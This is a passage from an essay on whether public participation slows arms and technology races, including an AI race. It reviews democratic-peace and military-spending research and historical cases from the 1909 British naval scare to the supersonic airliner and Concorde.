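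Others doubt that speaking up is worth the effort. The Collective Intelligence Project surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries, all online and most of them young. Of these, 48.7 per cent said that one of the main things stopping them from having a say in community decisions was that their view would not change anything. That was a reasonable view for most Americans who wanted a slower AI race in 2026, because no ballot in the country included a question about its speed.

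## Whether more democratic states arm and fight less

If ordinary people are more cautious than their leaders, countries where the public has more power should arm and fight less. Political scientists have tested this idea for decades, mostly by counting conflicts. Their best-known finding, the democratic peace, is that democracies rarely fight each other. *Reassessing the Democratic Peace* (Hegre, Bernhard and Teorell, 2018) calls it one of the most robust findings in international relations. Scholars still disagree about the cause. Some credit habits of compromise that democracies carry over from domestic politics, and others the institutions that hold leaders to account. A few credit trade or settled borders instead.

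The democratic peace, the finding that democracies rarely fight each other, does not show whether they race less. It does not cover rivalries with non-democracies, such as the United States' arms race with the Soviet Union and its current competition with China. Rivals can also race for decades without fighting. The two superpowers built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads during the Cold War but never went to war with each other, so a list of wars would miss their arms race.

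### Leaders who fall for weakness or for aggression

*Domestic Political Survival and International Conflict* (Baliga, Lucca and Sjöström, 2011) models arming as well as fighting. Two leaders each choose between a peaceful act and an aggressive one, which may be an attack or a new weapon. Neither knows how averse the other is to aggression. The median citizen wants to match whatever the rival does, as in a stag hunt. A minority of citizens, the hawks, always want aggression, and a smaller minority, the doves, never do.

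Citizens then support their leader if they would have made the same choice. The consequences depend on the regime:

- A dictator stays in power whatever happens.
- The leader of a limited democracy falls if he stays peaceful while the rival is aggressive. The hawks are numerous enough to save a leader who was too aggressive, but the doves are too few to save one who was too peaceful.
- The leader of a full democracy needs the median citizen's support, so he also falls if he is aggressive towards a peaceful rival.

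Suppose aggression gains a country 2 against a peaceful rival, staying peaceful loses it 5 against an aggressive one, and holding office is worth 1 to the leader. Let *a* be the chance that the rival is aggressive. A dictator chooses aggression if its cost to him is below 5*a* + 2(1 − *a*). In a limited democracy, aggression also protects the leader's job when the rival is aggressive, which raises that limit by *a*. In a full democracy, the limit rises by *a* for the same reason but falls by 1 − *a*, because an aggressive leader loses his job if the rival is peaceful. The table gives the highest cost at which each leader would still choose aggression.

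| Chance that the rival is aggressive | Dictatorship | Limited democracy | Full democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| **50%** | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| **80%** | 4.4 | 5.2 | 5.0 |

The limited democracy is the most aggressive in every row. The full democracy is the most peaceful towards a calm rival but more aggressive than the dictatorship towards a hostile one. Each leader becomes more aggressive when he expects aggression from the other, which widens these differences.

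Baliga and colleagues tested the model on militarised disputes from 1816 to 2000, which include threats and shows of force as well as wars. They sorted countries by their scores on the Polity index, which runs from −10 for the most autocratic to 10 for the most democratic, and treated the middle third as limited democracies. Britain falls into this group until 1879, and so does Germany at the start of the First World War.

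Pairs of limited democracies had the most disputes. By one statistical method, two dictatorships were 35 per cent less likely to have a dispute than two limited democracies, and two full democracies were 95 per cent less likely. By the other method, the figures were 59 and 74 per cent. When an opponent ceased to be fully democratic, the likelihood of a dispute rose faster for full democracies than for other regimes, although one of the three comparisons behind this result was too imprecise to support it.

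When a dictatorship becomes a full democracy, its chance of a dispute with another full democracy falls by about 90 per cent, but its chance of a dispute with a dictatorship falls by only about 12 per cent. This is the most relevant estimate for a race with China. If technology races follow the same pattern, giving the public more power in one country does little to restrain the race while its rival remains a dictatorship.

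The evidence that limited democracies are more prone to conflict is weaker for recent decades. Few countries were limited democracies after 1945, and most of the differences between them and other regimes are no longer statistically clear. Baliga and colleagues also found no sign of a democratic peace before the First World War.

Still, partial participation carries a risk under the model. A president may lose office for letting China take the lead in AI, while people who think the race is unnecessary have no comparable way to punish him. He then has the incentives of a leader in a limited democracy, even in a country with free elections.

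### Elections, civil society and women's votes

The Polity index combines several features of government in one number, so it cannot show which of them prevents conflict. Hegre and colleagues separated these features using data from the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project, for which more than 2,600 experts rated 173 countries. They studied disputes from 1900 to 2010 in which at least one person died.

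Hegre and colleagues measured elections, checks by legislatures, checks by courts, media freedom, and participation in civil society, meaning unions, campaign groups, churches and other organisations outside the state. Tested separately, each was associated with fewer deadly disputes when both countries scored highly. When all five were tested together, the effect of elections disappeared and media freedom lost most of its effect. Checks by legislatures and courts kept some of their effect, and civil society participation kept the most. The extent of the right to vote made no separate difference.

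Hegre and colleagues suggest that elections restrain leaders mainly when a vote is near, while legislatures and civil society can object at any time. Their civil society index covers whether policymakers routinely consult major organisations and how widely people take part in them, so it measures participatory governance better than any score for elections. A narrower index that left out consultation, women's participation and influence over the choice of candidates predicted disputes less well.

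However, countries with fair elections usually also have strong legislatures and a lively civil society. The five measures were correlated at 0.77 or higher in 2010, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Elections may also protect the freedoms that civil society needs, in which case part of the estimated effect of civil society is due to elections.

Barnhart, Dafoe and colleagues (2018), in *The Suffragist Peace*, argue that whether democracies fight less depends on who can vote. Across 15 survey experiments with about 14,000 respondents in six countries, 51 per cent of men and 38 per cent of women approved of using force. In their comparison of pairs of countries between 1816 and 2010, two democracies in which women could vote were 72 per cent less likely to have a dispute than two autocracies, and 57 per cent less likely than two democracies in which only men could vote. Between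 1816 and 1892, when no democracy let women vote, pairs of countries had more disputes as they became more democratic.

A democracy paired with an autocracy was also roughly 30 per cent less likely to have a dispute if its women could vote. This figure is more hopeful for a race with China than the 12 per cent from Baliga and colleagues, though it compares democracies with and without women's suffrage rather than a democracy with a dictatorship.

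The cause is hard to establish because many democracies gave women the vote between 1915 and 1922, when much else was changing, and by 1955 only Sudan and Switzerland had not. To address this, Barnhart and colleagues compared each pair of countries with itself within a single decade, and the link remained. But the gap between men and women may not hold in every crisis. Barnhart and colleagues note that it was small in Sagan and Valentino's experiment on bombing Iran, where women may even have been more willing than men to use nuclear weapons to save American soldiers.

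### Military budgets

Military spending is a more direct measure of arms racing than disputes are. Fordham and Walker (2005), in *Kantian Liberalism, Regime Type, and Military Resource Allocation*, found that democracies had devoted fewer resources to their armed forces than other states since 1816, although regime type was not necessarily the strongest influence. *Bearing the Defense Burden, 1886-1989* reports the same pattern.

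Democracies can spend a much smaller share of national income on the military than autocracies do. *Political Accountability and Military Spending* (2022) cites an estimate by Brauner that each extra point on the Polity scale goes with a 2 per cent fall in that share. Over the 20 points from full autocracy to full democracy, the total fall is 40 per cent if the falls are added together, or about a third if they compound. The article itself estimates that accountability cuts the share by as much as 49 per cent, which would take a country from 4 per cent of national income to about 2.

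Civil society and the media had the strongest effect on military spending, much as civil society did on deadly disputes. In 2020, for example, President Jair Bolsonaro of Brazil proposed a 49 per cent rise in the defence budget, which would have made it larger than the education budget. After an outcry from the press and citizens, he cut the proposal to less than the education budget.

Cause and effect may run both ways, because a powerful army can prevent a country from becoming democratic. *Political Accountability and Military Spending* cites Kimenyi and Mbaku's study of 87 countries, which found that military spending hindered democratisation in developing countries. The article therefore predicts each country's present accountability from its accumulated experience of accountability, which this year's budget cannot change. This approach is sensible, but a long democratic history may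 also bring reliable allies and peaceful borders, which would reduce spending regardless of present accountability.

A bigger problem with applying these averages to a race is that democracies tend to face fewer threats. *Democracy, external threat, and military spending* finds that from 1952 to 2000, autocracies were nearly twice as likely as democracies to face a significant threat from abroad. Democracies spent considerably less on their militaries than other states when they faced no such threat, but no less when they did.

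An invented example shows how the average can mislead. Suppose every threatened country spends 5 per cent of its income on the military, while unthreatened democracies spend 1.5 per cent and unthreatened autocracies 3 per cent. If a fifth of democracies and two fifths of autocracies are threatened, democracies spend 2.2 per cent on average and autocracies 3.8 per cent. The average democracy then spends 42 per cent less than the average autocracy, even though threatened democracies and threatened autocracies spend the same. Countries in a race usually feel threatened, so the relevant comparison here is between threatened states.

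Taiwan is an exception. *Threats, Alliances, and Electorates* describes two decades in which China's defence budget grew at double-digit rates while Taiwan's shrank. It attributes the fall largely to Taiwan's move to democracy, which strengthened public demand for other spending and gave more people the power to block a larger defence budget. Voters can therefore hold down military spending even when a powerful rival is nearby, though China continued to arm.

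The relationship has also changed over time. According to *Military Burden and the Democracy Puzzle*, more democratic countries spent more on their armed forces than autocracies did before the First World War, and less after 1920. *Political Accountability and Military Spending* reports Rota's finding that, between 1880 and 1938, effective public participation reduced military spending more than constraints on the executive did. This counts against Caverley's expectation that poorer voters would favour arms because richer taxpayers would cover much of the cost. Those voters may have preferred that the rich pay for pensions and schools.

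### The pursuit of nuclear weapons

An attempt to build a nuclear weapon is a clearer sign of military ambition than the size of a military budget. Most studies have found that democracies and autocracies are about equally likely to try to build one. Way and Weeks (2014), in *Making It Personal*, argued that these studies missed a difference between personalist dictatorships and other autocracies. In a personalist dictatorship, one ruler dominates the army, the security services and any ruling party, as Saddam Hussein did in Iraq and Muammar Gaddafi did in Libya.

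Such a ruler has an unusual reason to want nuclear weapons. A strong conventional army could deter foreign attack, but its generals might overthrow him. A nuclear programme gives the new military power to scientists, who threaten him less, and few people at home can stop him from funding it.

In a 2012 draft of the article, Way and Weeks used two lists of nuclear programmes between 1946 and 2009. On one list, personalist dictatorships were pursuing nuclear weapons in 5.4 per cent of their years, and all other regimes in 2.7 per cent. On the other, the figures were 7 and 2.1 per cent. After adjusting for wealth, military resources and the number of neighbours, they estimated that the odds of pursuit were about five or six times higher for personalist dictatorships.

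Part of this gap could arise because badly run dictatorships take longer to finish a bomb. Way and Weeks therefore separately analysed when programmes began. In their simplest model, personalist dictators were about two and a half times as likely as other leaders to start one in a given year, though this estimate is based on only 15 to 17 programmes.

These results are better evidence that checks on leaders restrain them than that public participation does. A party committee or a group of generals that can remove the ruler may restrain him without consulting the public. Public opinion can even favor arming, and Way and Weeks note that nuclear weapons have often been popular in France, India and Pakistan. Their data exclude countries once they have the bomb, so the data cannot show whether democracies with nuclear weapons build up their arsenals more slowly.

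### What the indices leave out

None of these indices measures public control of technology. Polity rates how leaders gain office and who can check them, and V-Dem's broader measures describe the political system as a whole. A country can score highly on both while its citizens and legislators have little power over a particular weapon. In Chile, for example, a law reserved a share of copper export revenue for arms from 1958 until 2020, whether or not Congress agreed, and the country was a democracy for the last three decades of that period.

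Secrecy can widen the gap. Attlee's government hid its decision to build the bomb from a freely elected Parliament, and a legislature cannot refuse money for a project it does not know about. Civil society and the press seem to restrain leaders more than elections do, but they depend even more on knowing what the government is doing. They may therefore have much more effect on ordinary budgets and open disputes than on secret weapons research.

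A country can also be racing while spending a low share of its national income on its military. A democracy that spends 3 per cent of a $30 trillion income on its armed forces would spend $900 billion, which is more than the $800 billion an autocracy would spend at 4 per cent of a $20 trillion income. The spending figures cover armed forces, defence ministries and similar bodies, so they leave out what private companies spend on developing AI.

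## What happened when publics took part in weapons races

Histories of individual weapons are a better guide to the public's influence than national averages, provided the same questions are asked of each: who had a say, what they knew, which decision changed, and what else could explain the change.

### Britain's naval scare of 1909

Edwardian Britons thought their country was safe as long as the Royal Navy had more modern battleships than the next two navies combined. In late 1908 the Admiralty, the ministry that ran the navy, received reports that Germany was secretly ordering dreadnoughts, the newest and most powerful battleships, ahead of its published schedule. British planners had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, when Britain would have 18. They now expected Germany to have 17 and feared it could have 21. Germany turned out to have ten, according to Seligmann's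 *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*.

Voters had no direct say in how many ships Britain ordered, but they could press the Liberal government through by-elections, newspapers and patriotic societies such as the Navy League. Hamilton (2017) reports that by 1914 the three main patriotic leagues could claim more members and adherents than any political party. The opposition Unionists demanded eight new dreadnoughts immediately, and one of their MPs supplied the slogan "we want eight, and we won't wait".

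The Cabinet had agreed on a formula before this campaign took off, so the campaign cannot be credited with all eight ships. The Admiralty had asked for six ships and then eight, while David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill wanted four. Under the compromise, which the biography *Reginald McKenna* dates to late February, Britain would build four ships at once and four more if they proved necessary. McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, and his admirals had threatened to resign, and the foreign secretary had backed them. McKenna explained the plan to Parliament on 16 March, and the agitation spread through the country afterwards.

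The campaign may have decided whether Britain built the second four ships. Admiral Fisher, the navy's professional head, suspected that ministers were trying to avoid building them. At the end of March the Unionists fought a by-election in Croydon over these ships and raised their majority from 638 to 3,948, according to a press telegram headed *By-Election*. Their candidate also campaigned for tariffs, so the navy was not the only issue. When McKenna confirmed the second four in July, his main new evidence was that Italy and Austria had each adopted a programme of four large ships (Hansard, *Shipbuilding Naval Policy*, 1909). The public was therefore responsible for at most four of the eight ships, and possibly none, though it must have made the second four harder to drop.

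Seligmann and Epkenhans (2024) explain in *Surpassing the German Challenge* that more recent research takes the intelligence seriously, whereas historians once assumed that the naval lobby had invented the danger. Admiral Tirpitz, Germany's navy minister, admitted in late March that he had promised two contracts months early. He said he had wanted a better price, and that one shipyard had begun work early to avoid laying off workers. By his own later account, the British naval attaché in Berlin had given the Admiralty much the same innocent explanation the previous August.

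The Admiralty wrongly assumed that if Germany started battleships early, it would finish them early. Its intelligence chief thought German yards could complete a battleship in little more than two years, but they needed 36 to 40 months, partly because the near-monopoly that made their armour plate usually delivered it late.

German secrecy helped to prolong this mistake. The shipyard at Danzig refused to let the next attaché in, and he concluded that it was hiding something. Trevor Dawson, a senior manager at the arms firm Vickers who gathered information for the Admiralty, walked out onto the ice beside the yard and saw that work on a battleship's keel had begun. He could tell that the Germans had started early, but he could not tell from the ice that the armour would be late.

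Voters knew less than the Admiralty and depended for information on ministers, opposition politicians and businessmen such as H. H. Mulliner, whose company made naval guns. The Admiralty distrusted Mulliner because he stood to profit from a scare, although Dawson's company also sold guns and ships to the navy. By the time McKenna told the Commons in February 1911 that delays in Germany had proved his forecast wrong, Britain had already laid down all eight ships.

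### The missile gap

Half a century later, Americans made a similar mistake on a much larger scale. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the first satellite that October. American intelligence had detected only four to six ICBM tests when it wrote a 1958 National Intelligence Estimate, since published by the State Department, but its forecasts went far beyond what those tests had shown.

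| Source of the figure | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| **Joint forecast by US intelligence agencies, August 1958** | Up to 100 in 1960, perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| **Air Force analysts during the controversy** | Possibly hundreds |
| **CIA analysts during the controversy** | No more than a dozen |
| **Joint estimate after satellite photographs, September 1961** | No more than 25 |
| **Actual number** | 4 |

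The last figure comes from Day's *Of myths and missiles*. The 1958 forecast described what Soviet factories could produce, and politicians easily mistook it for a prediction of what Moscow would do.

Soviet secrecy made the error possible. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird 2013) points out that the United States had few well-placed human sources in the Soviet Union. Nikita Khrushchev also encouraged American fears by boasting about his missiles. American secrecy then stopped the public from learning of the doubts. President Eisenhower had photographs from U-2 spy planes that showed no large deployment, but the planes had covered only part of the country, and he could not publish the pictures without admitting that the flights violated Soviet airspace. British analysts had much the same evidence and made more accurate estimates of Soviet ICBMs, so missing facts don't fully explain the American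 error.

American voters had more power in 1960 than British voters had in 1909, because the supposed missile gap became an issue in that year's presidential election. John F. Kennedy accused the Republicans of letting the country fall behind. Day rejects the common story that officials withheld the facts from Kennedy until he took office. Voters certainly lacked those facts, and outbidding worked well for the opposition because nobody could publicly contradict it. Kennedy won the popular vote by less than 0.2 of a percentage point. With a margin that small, the missile gap may have decided the election, but so may anything else that moved a few votes.

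The build-up continued after the belief that had helped to justify it faded. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, examined satellite photographs soon after taking office. In February 1961 he said there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort to build ICBMs, according to the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*. In March Kennedy nevertheless asked Congress to speed up missile submarines and double the capacity to produce Minuteman ICBMs. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. In 1967 McNamara acknowledged that it would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

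Some of this build-up would have happened anyway. Eisenhower had already begun the Minuteman and submarine programmes, and the Air Force wanted many more missiles than Kennedy approved. The agency's own *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) concluded that intelligence estimates had contributed to the crisis but had not caused it. The scare probably made the build-up faster and larger. It also led Kennedy to promise strength, and he could not easily abandon that promise when the gap turned out not to exist.

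### Missile defence in the suburbs

McNamara's 1967 speech also announced Sentinel, a network of nuclear-armed missiles that would shoot down incoming missiles. *Stopping Sentinel*, a chapter about the scientists who opposed the system, describes it as President Johnson's answer to a new missile gap that Republicans were preparing to use against him, as Kennedy had used the old one against them. Officially, Sentinel was a limited defence against China, which then had no missiles that could reach America.

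A defensive system can speed up a race by making a rival doubt that it could still retaliate. If the Soviet Union wanted to be sure that 100 warheads would reach their targets, and an American defence could stop half of those launched, the Soviets would need 200. The Pentagon had already reacted this way to a Soviet system around Moscow, which had fewer than 100 interceptors, by using it as an excuse to develop thousands of additional warheads.

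Eight of the first ten areas the Army surveyed for Sentinel bases were near major cities. The main interceptor had a range of about 400 miles, so it could have defended a city from far away. Critics suspected that the Pentagon wanted the option of expanding Sentinel into a much larger defence against the Soviet Union. The Pentagon's research director, John Foster, admitted at a public briefing that Sentinel might "thicken" in that way.

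Residents had no formal power over the sites, but unlike the publics of 1909 and 1960, they had among them people who knew enough to check the government's claims. In October 1968 a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory read in his community newspaper that the Army was planning a base near Chicago. He and his colleagues spent two weeks studying published material, then went to the press and spoke at public meetings. When an Army colonel refused "for security reasons" to say how far from Chicago the base could be, they pointed out to reporters that anyone could work out the distance from the missile's well-publicised range.

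At a meeting in the suburb of Westchester, all but about 25 of the nearly 400 people opposed the base. More than 2,000 people attended a meeting in Reading, Massachusetts. Senator Charles Percy of Illinois was receiving between 750 and 1,000 letters a week, almost all of them against the system.

Many of these residents were worried about accidental explosions and the value of their homes. The scientists thought the arms race was a far greater danger, but they found that accidents alarmed people more. They accepted that an accident was very unlikely, but argued that a Chinese attack on Chicago might be no more likely. Their campaign gave residents accurate information about where the missiles needed to be, but also frightened them by emphasizing the least probable danger.

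In March 1969 President Nixon moved the bases away from the cities, renamed the system Safeguard and made protecting American ICBMs its main purpose. Many of the scientists thought they had gained little, because missile defence might be easier to build where fewer people objected. But the protests had persuaded Congress to judge the system for itself. That summer the Senate let the first two sites go ahead only after Vice-President Agnew broke a tie. In 1970 its Armed Services Committee refused to approve four sites intended mainly for defence against China. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972 then limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two sites and 200 interceptors each.

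The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, gave Congress unusually direct evidence of a connection when he testified that he had accepted the treaty partly because he had concluded, after more than three years of trying, that Congress would not authorise the full system. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* partly supports this by showing that Nixon and Henry Kissinger had not originally wanted such tight limits.

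Public opposition could not have produced the treaty by itself. Soviet leaders had also concluded that a race in missile defence was against their interests, as the National Security Archive notes. Kissinger had expected them to reject an American proposal for strict limits, but they accepted it. Without Soviet agreement, the protests might have left the United States with a small defence and no treaty. Some senators also voted for Safeguard because the administration called it a bargaining chip, so the missiles Congress did approve may have helped the talks. The treaty stopped a race in defences, but according to the Archive it may have reduced competition in offensive weapons only marginally.

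### The nuclear freeze

The freeze movement of the early 1980s opposed the arms race as a whole. It wanted both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with verification. The Arms Control Association's *Freeze!* cites a Gallup poll of September 1981 in which 70 per cent of Americans thought nuclear war was a real possibility, and 30 per cent thought the chances were good or that it was certain. As many as a million people marched in New York in June 1982. That year voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot, but the votes were not binding.

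By then, both governments could use satellites to count each other's missiles fairly accurately, and many of the figures were public. President Reagan argued that the Soviet Union was ahead. His critics could reply that each side had far more weapons than it needed to destroy the other, which was true whichever side was slightly ahead. Their case therefore depended less on an accurate estimate of the rival's forces than the arguments of 1909 and 1960 had.

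The freeze movement's clearest success in Congress was brief. In December 1982 Congress held up money for a new ICBM, the MX. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, wrote that no modern president had lost a vote over an important weapons appropriation before. In May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution, but three weeks later it voted to fund the MX. The Senate rejected the freeze that autumn. In November the United States began deploying new medium-range missiles in Western Europe despite enormous protests there, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on limiting them.

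In *Domestic Society and International Cooperation*, the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf (1998) argues that protest still mattered. He identifies three ways it can move a government towards arms control. Protesters can make a president worry about the next election. They can strengthen members of Congress who are prepared to withhold money until the president negotiates, as happened with the MX missile. And officials can use activists' ideas when arguing with other officials.

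In his companion article, *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998), Knopf criticises earlier studies of arms control for treating domestic politics only as an obstacle to agreement, or the public as an audience that merely reacts to its leaders. He argues that protest can make a government want an agreement in the first place. This is the reverse of Fearon's account, in which the domestic audience matters because it makes backing down harder.

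Other writers make much larger claims for the movement. According to an essay published by History News Network, nuclear arms control and disarmament have resulted "primarily from the efforts of a worldwide citizens' campaign". In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner writes that the Reagan administration fought the freeze hard but adapted its policy to the public mood. Reagan blamed "Soviet agents" for starting the movement. The conservative campaigner Terry Dolan complained that the peace movement had "co-opted the administration", which Wittner considers an exaggeration.

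Sceptics credit Reagan. The publisher's summary of Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* acknowledges that many observers think activists had a negligible influence on the end of the Cold War. On this view, Reagan's military build-up made Soviet leaders willing to bargain, and activists didn't need to persuade him because he already disliked nuclear weapons. The timing of later events supports the sceptics. The movement was in decline by the time Reagan won 49 states in 1984, and the treaty abolishing medium-range missiles came in 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev had begun to open up the Soviet Union.

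The earlier dates support Knopf's view. Reagan proposed abolishing those missiles in November 1981, a few weeks after mass protests in Western Europe and long before his build-up could have had much effect. Hardly anyone expected Moscow to agree, so the offer may have been meant mostly to calm the protesters. Six years later Gorbachev accepted something very close to it. Public pressure seems to have prompted the offer, and a change in Soviet leadership then led to a treaty.

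This supports the modest claim that protest brought the United States into negotiations sooner than it would otherwise have gone. It is harder to tell from Knopf's case studies whether protest usually does this, because in every one the president eventually sought some kind of agreement. The cases are Eisenhower's early initiatives, the campaign for a test ban, the decision to begin the talks that led to the 1972 agreements, and Reagan's presidency.

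Evangelista suggests that activists may also have influenced the Soviet government. He studied the networks of scientists and physicians that promoted arms control in Moscow as well as in the West. American opinion polls and votes in Congress would not show any influence they had in Moscow.

### Sweden and Switzerland

Sweden and Switzerland both considered building nuclear weapons in the 1950s. They wanted to deter an invasion, not to dominate anyone, so we can learn less about races from them than from the superpowers. But comparing them is useful because their publics reached different conclusions.

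Swedish research on nuclear weapons began in 1945 among a small circle of politicians, officers and scientists. In 1954 the supreme commander, Nils Swedlund, argued openly for acquiring the bomb. According to Physics Today's *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*, the debate that followed forced the political parties to choose a side. The Conservatives favoured the bomb. The governing Social Democrats were divided, and their women's federation, led by Inga Thorsson, firmly opposed it. According to *Sweden's Debate on the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1973), this disagreement threatened the party's unity when it was especially vulnerable to a split.

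Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, put off deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. *Sweden has long opposed nuclear weapons* (2024) credits the delay with allowing critics, many of them women, to become prominent. The National Security Archive's *Will Sweden Go Nuclear?* (2016) reports that in the mid-1960s General Torsten Rapp kept asking for research money and Erlander kept postponing an answer, although he had already decided privately against the bomb. Sweden gave up the programme in 1968, when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

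The Swedish public took part in this debate without knowing how far the work had gone. The party's compromise permitted "defence research", which covered almost any research on nuclear weapons, according to the encyclopedia article *Swedish nuclear weapons program*. By 1968 Sweden could have produced a weapon within a few years. The anti-nuclear group Folkkampanjen dates the full disclosure of the work to an April 1985 report in the newspaper *Ny Teknik*.

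Public opposition was only one reason for the decision. Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, also points to American pressure, stronger international norms against new nuclear states, and a conflict between the weapons programme and plans for civilian nuclear power. Cole, in *Atomic Bombast*, adds that Swedish leaders feared a bomb would make their country a target, and that they could not pay for a bomb, a welfare state and strong conventional forces all at once. The public debate probably mattered most by delaying the decision, because a government that had decided in 1955 would have faced fewer of these objections.

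Unlike Swedish voters, Swiss voters had a formal right to decide. In 1962 they rejected a constitutional ban on nuclear weapons by 537,138 votes to 286,895. In May 1963 they voted on whether any future decision to acquire such weapons should go to a referendum. MDWiki's *1963 Swiss referendums* records that 62.2 per cent voted no, on a turnout of 48.8 per cent, which left the decision to the authorities.

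Switzerland never built a bomb either. A 1964 scandal over the cost of new fighter aircraft damaged confidence in expensive military projects. The government signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and dissolved its last nuclear-weapons planning group in 1988. Since Sweden and Switzerland had the same outcome, the pressures they shared, such as cost and the new treaty, must explain a good deal of it. They may not explain all of it, because Sweden's programme was much closer to a weapon, so its public had more to stop.

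### The pattern, and how much to trust it

The direction of public pressure depended less on how much power people had than on what they were arguing about.

| Case | Main subject of the argument | Strongest public power | Likely effect of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naval scare** | German shipbuilding | By-elections | Up to four more battleships |
| **Missile gap** | Soviet missiles | A presidential election | A faster, larger build-up |
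| **Sentinel** | American bases near homes | Pressure on Congress | New sites, then a smaller system |
| **Freeze** | The danger of nuclear war | Advisory votes and pressure on Congress | Earlier negotiations |
| **Sweden** | Whether Sweden should have the bomb | Influence within the governing party | Delay |
| **Switzerland** | Whether to restrict a Swiss bomb | Binding referendums | None visible |

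In the two cases of escalation, people argued about a rival's forces, which they could not inspect, so alarm was the cautious response to what they had heard. Residents near Chicago argued about their own government's weapon, and they could learn its range, site and dangers from physicists who lived nearby. This fits Snyder's hope that debate can expose bad arguments for arming, but only where someone independent can get the facts.

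The public also had most influence where leaders were already divided. The British Cabinet was evenly split in 1909, as was the US Senate over Safeguard, and Sweden's governing party could not agree. In these cases, people outside government helped one side prevail. None of the six cases shows the public overruling a united leadership.

Selection bias weakens all of this evidence, because these cases are famous partly for their drama. Suppose protesters oppose 20 weapons programmes, and governments later cut five of them purely to save money. A historian who studied only those five would find protest followed by restraint every time, even though the protests had no effect. It is also easy to find protest movements that failed. Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament brought tens of thousands of people onto the streets from the late 1950s, but Britain kept its nuclear weapons.

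Hindsight also makes these decisions hard to judge. The Admiralty did not know about the late armour during the naval scare, which looks foolish now because Germany had only ten dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. A royal commission later accepted the Admiralty's reasoning that Britain could correct an over-estimate in future programmes but might be unable to correct an under-estimate. Churchill thought that Britain's naval lead in 1914 depended largely on the ships of 1909. Hindsight affects judgements of restraint too. The limits of 1972 seem wise partly because no nuclear attack followed, and nobody can test how much luck was involved.

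The contrast between debating a rival and debating one's own weapons also comes from six cases examined in hindsight, and it has at least one clear exception. Indians could debate their own country's bomb, and most welcomed the 1998 tests.

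## Whether one side's restraint carries over to its rivals

When the public stops its own country's programme, the race slows only if rivals also hold back. If they carry on, the country has dropped out of the race, which is wise if winning was worth nothing but may otherwise be disastrous. Landemore and Tang expect a reassured rival to hold back too, while realists expect it to take the lead, hence the warning that if America slows down, China wins.

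A small calculation shows how much depends on the prize. Suppose holding back saves a country 1 in money and accidents whatever its rival does. The country gains another 4 if the rival also holds back, and loses *L* if the rival goes ahead. If *p* is the chance that the rival follows, holding back pays when

1 + 4*p* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

If *L* is 5, holding back is the better choice only when *p* is above 44 per cent. If *L* is 50 because the prize is military supremacy, *p* must be above about 91 per cent. If *L* is less than 1, holding back is the better choice even when the rival is certain to go ahead.

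### The supersonic airliner

President Kennedy committed the United States to building a supersonic airliner in June 1963. Britain and France were already developing their own, Concorde, and Pan American World Airways had taken options on six. *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter on the politics of the project, likens the government's reasoning to the reasoning behind the nuclear arms race. Officials seem to have realised that the aircraft was premature and might never pay, but they saw no way out of the competition. The Stanford Research Institute, which supplied the market estimates for Kennedy's proposal, had found no economic justification for the plane.

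An aircraft flying faster than sound produces a shock wave, which people hear as a loud bang across a strip of ground tens of miles wide. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) subjected Oklahoma City to eight of these sonic booms a day for five months. More than 15,000 people complained, and only 73 per cent of those polled at the end thought they could learn to live with the noise. The airliner Boeing designed would have produced louder booms than those in the test.

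William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, co-founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967 and ran it from home in the evenings. He sent newspapers maps of the "bang zones" that supersonic airliners would create. Two official reviews in 1969 supported the critics. One found that the foreign competition used to justify the American programme was not materialising, because Concorde looked too noisy and too expensive to run. President Nixon tried to keep both reviews confidential and went ahead with the programme, saying that he wanted the country to keep leading the world in air transport.

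Publishing the facts did not change Congress's mind at first. After Representative Henry Reuss forced the release of one review in 1969, Congress still approved the money by a wide margin. The majority disappeared only after environmental groups made the plane an issue in the 1970 elections. In March 1971 the House voted against further funding by 215 to 204, and the Senate by 51 to 46. Nixon had lobbied uncommitted senators until the vote, according to members of Congress cited in *Senate Defeats SST*. Suisman, in *The Great Boomdoggle*, credits the defeat to the citizens' movement and the sonic booms. *The Supersonic Transport* also credits the movement with a large part, but concludes that Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had better uses for the money. The campaign probably made Congress examine the plane, which was then hard to defend.

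The vote did not stop Concorde. Sakade's *Trapped in a Loveless Marriage* shows from British cabinet papers that ministers knew by September 1970 that they would lose any further money they spent, even on the most favourable assumptions. But their 1962 treaty with France had no exit clause, and the attorney-general warned of damages of up to £230 million. Edward Heath's government also wanted France's goodwill while it negotiated to join the European Economic Community. After cancelling its own plane, the United States pressed Britain to cancel Concorde, partly to save face. That pressure may have made cancellation harder, because the French government thought cancelling would look like surrender to the Americans.

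In 1974 Harold Wilson's government tried again to withdraw from Concorde but had to settle for a limit of 16 aircraft. By then Pan American and the other foreign airlines had given up their options, which left only the national airlines of Britain and France as customers. Hansard (1981) gives the development cost as £1,126 million and shows that British manufacturers had recovered only £147 million of the £368 million they spent on production. Another ministerial answer in Hansard put the net cost to the British public at £849 million, or about £2 billion in 1979 prices.

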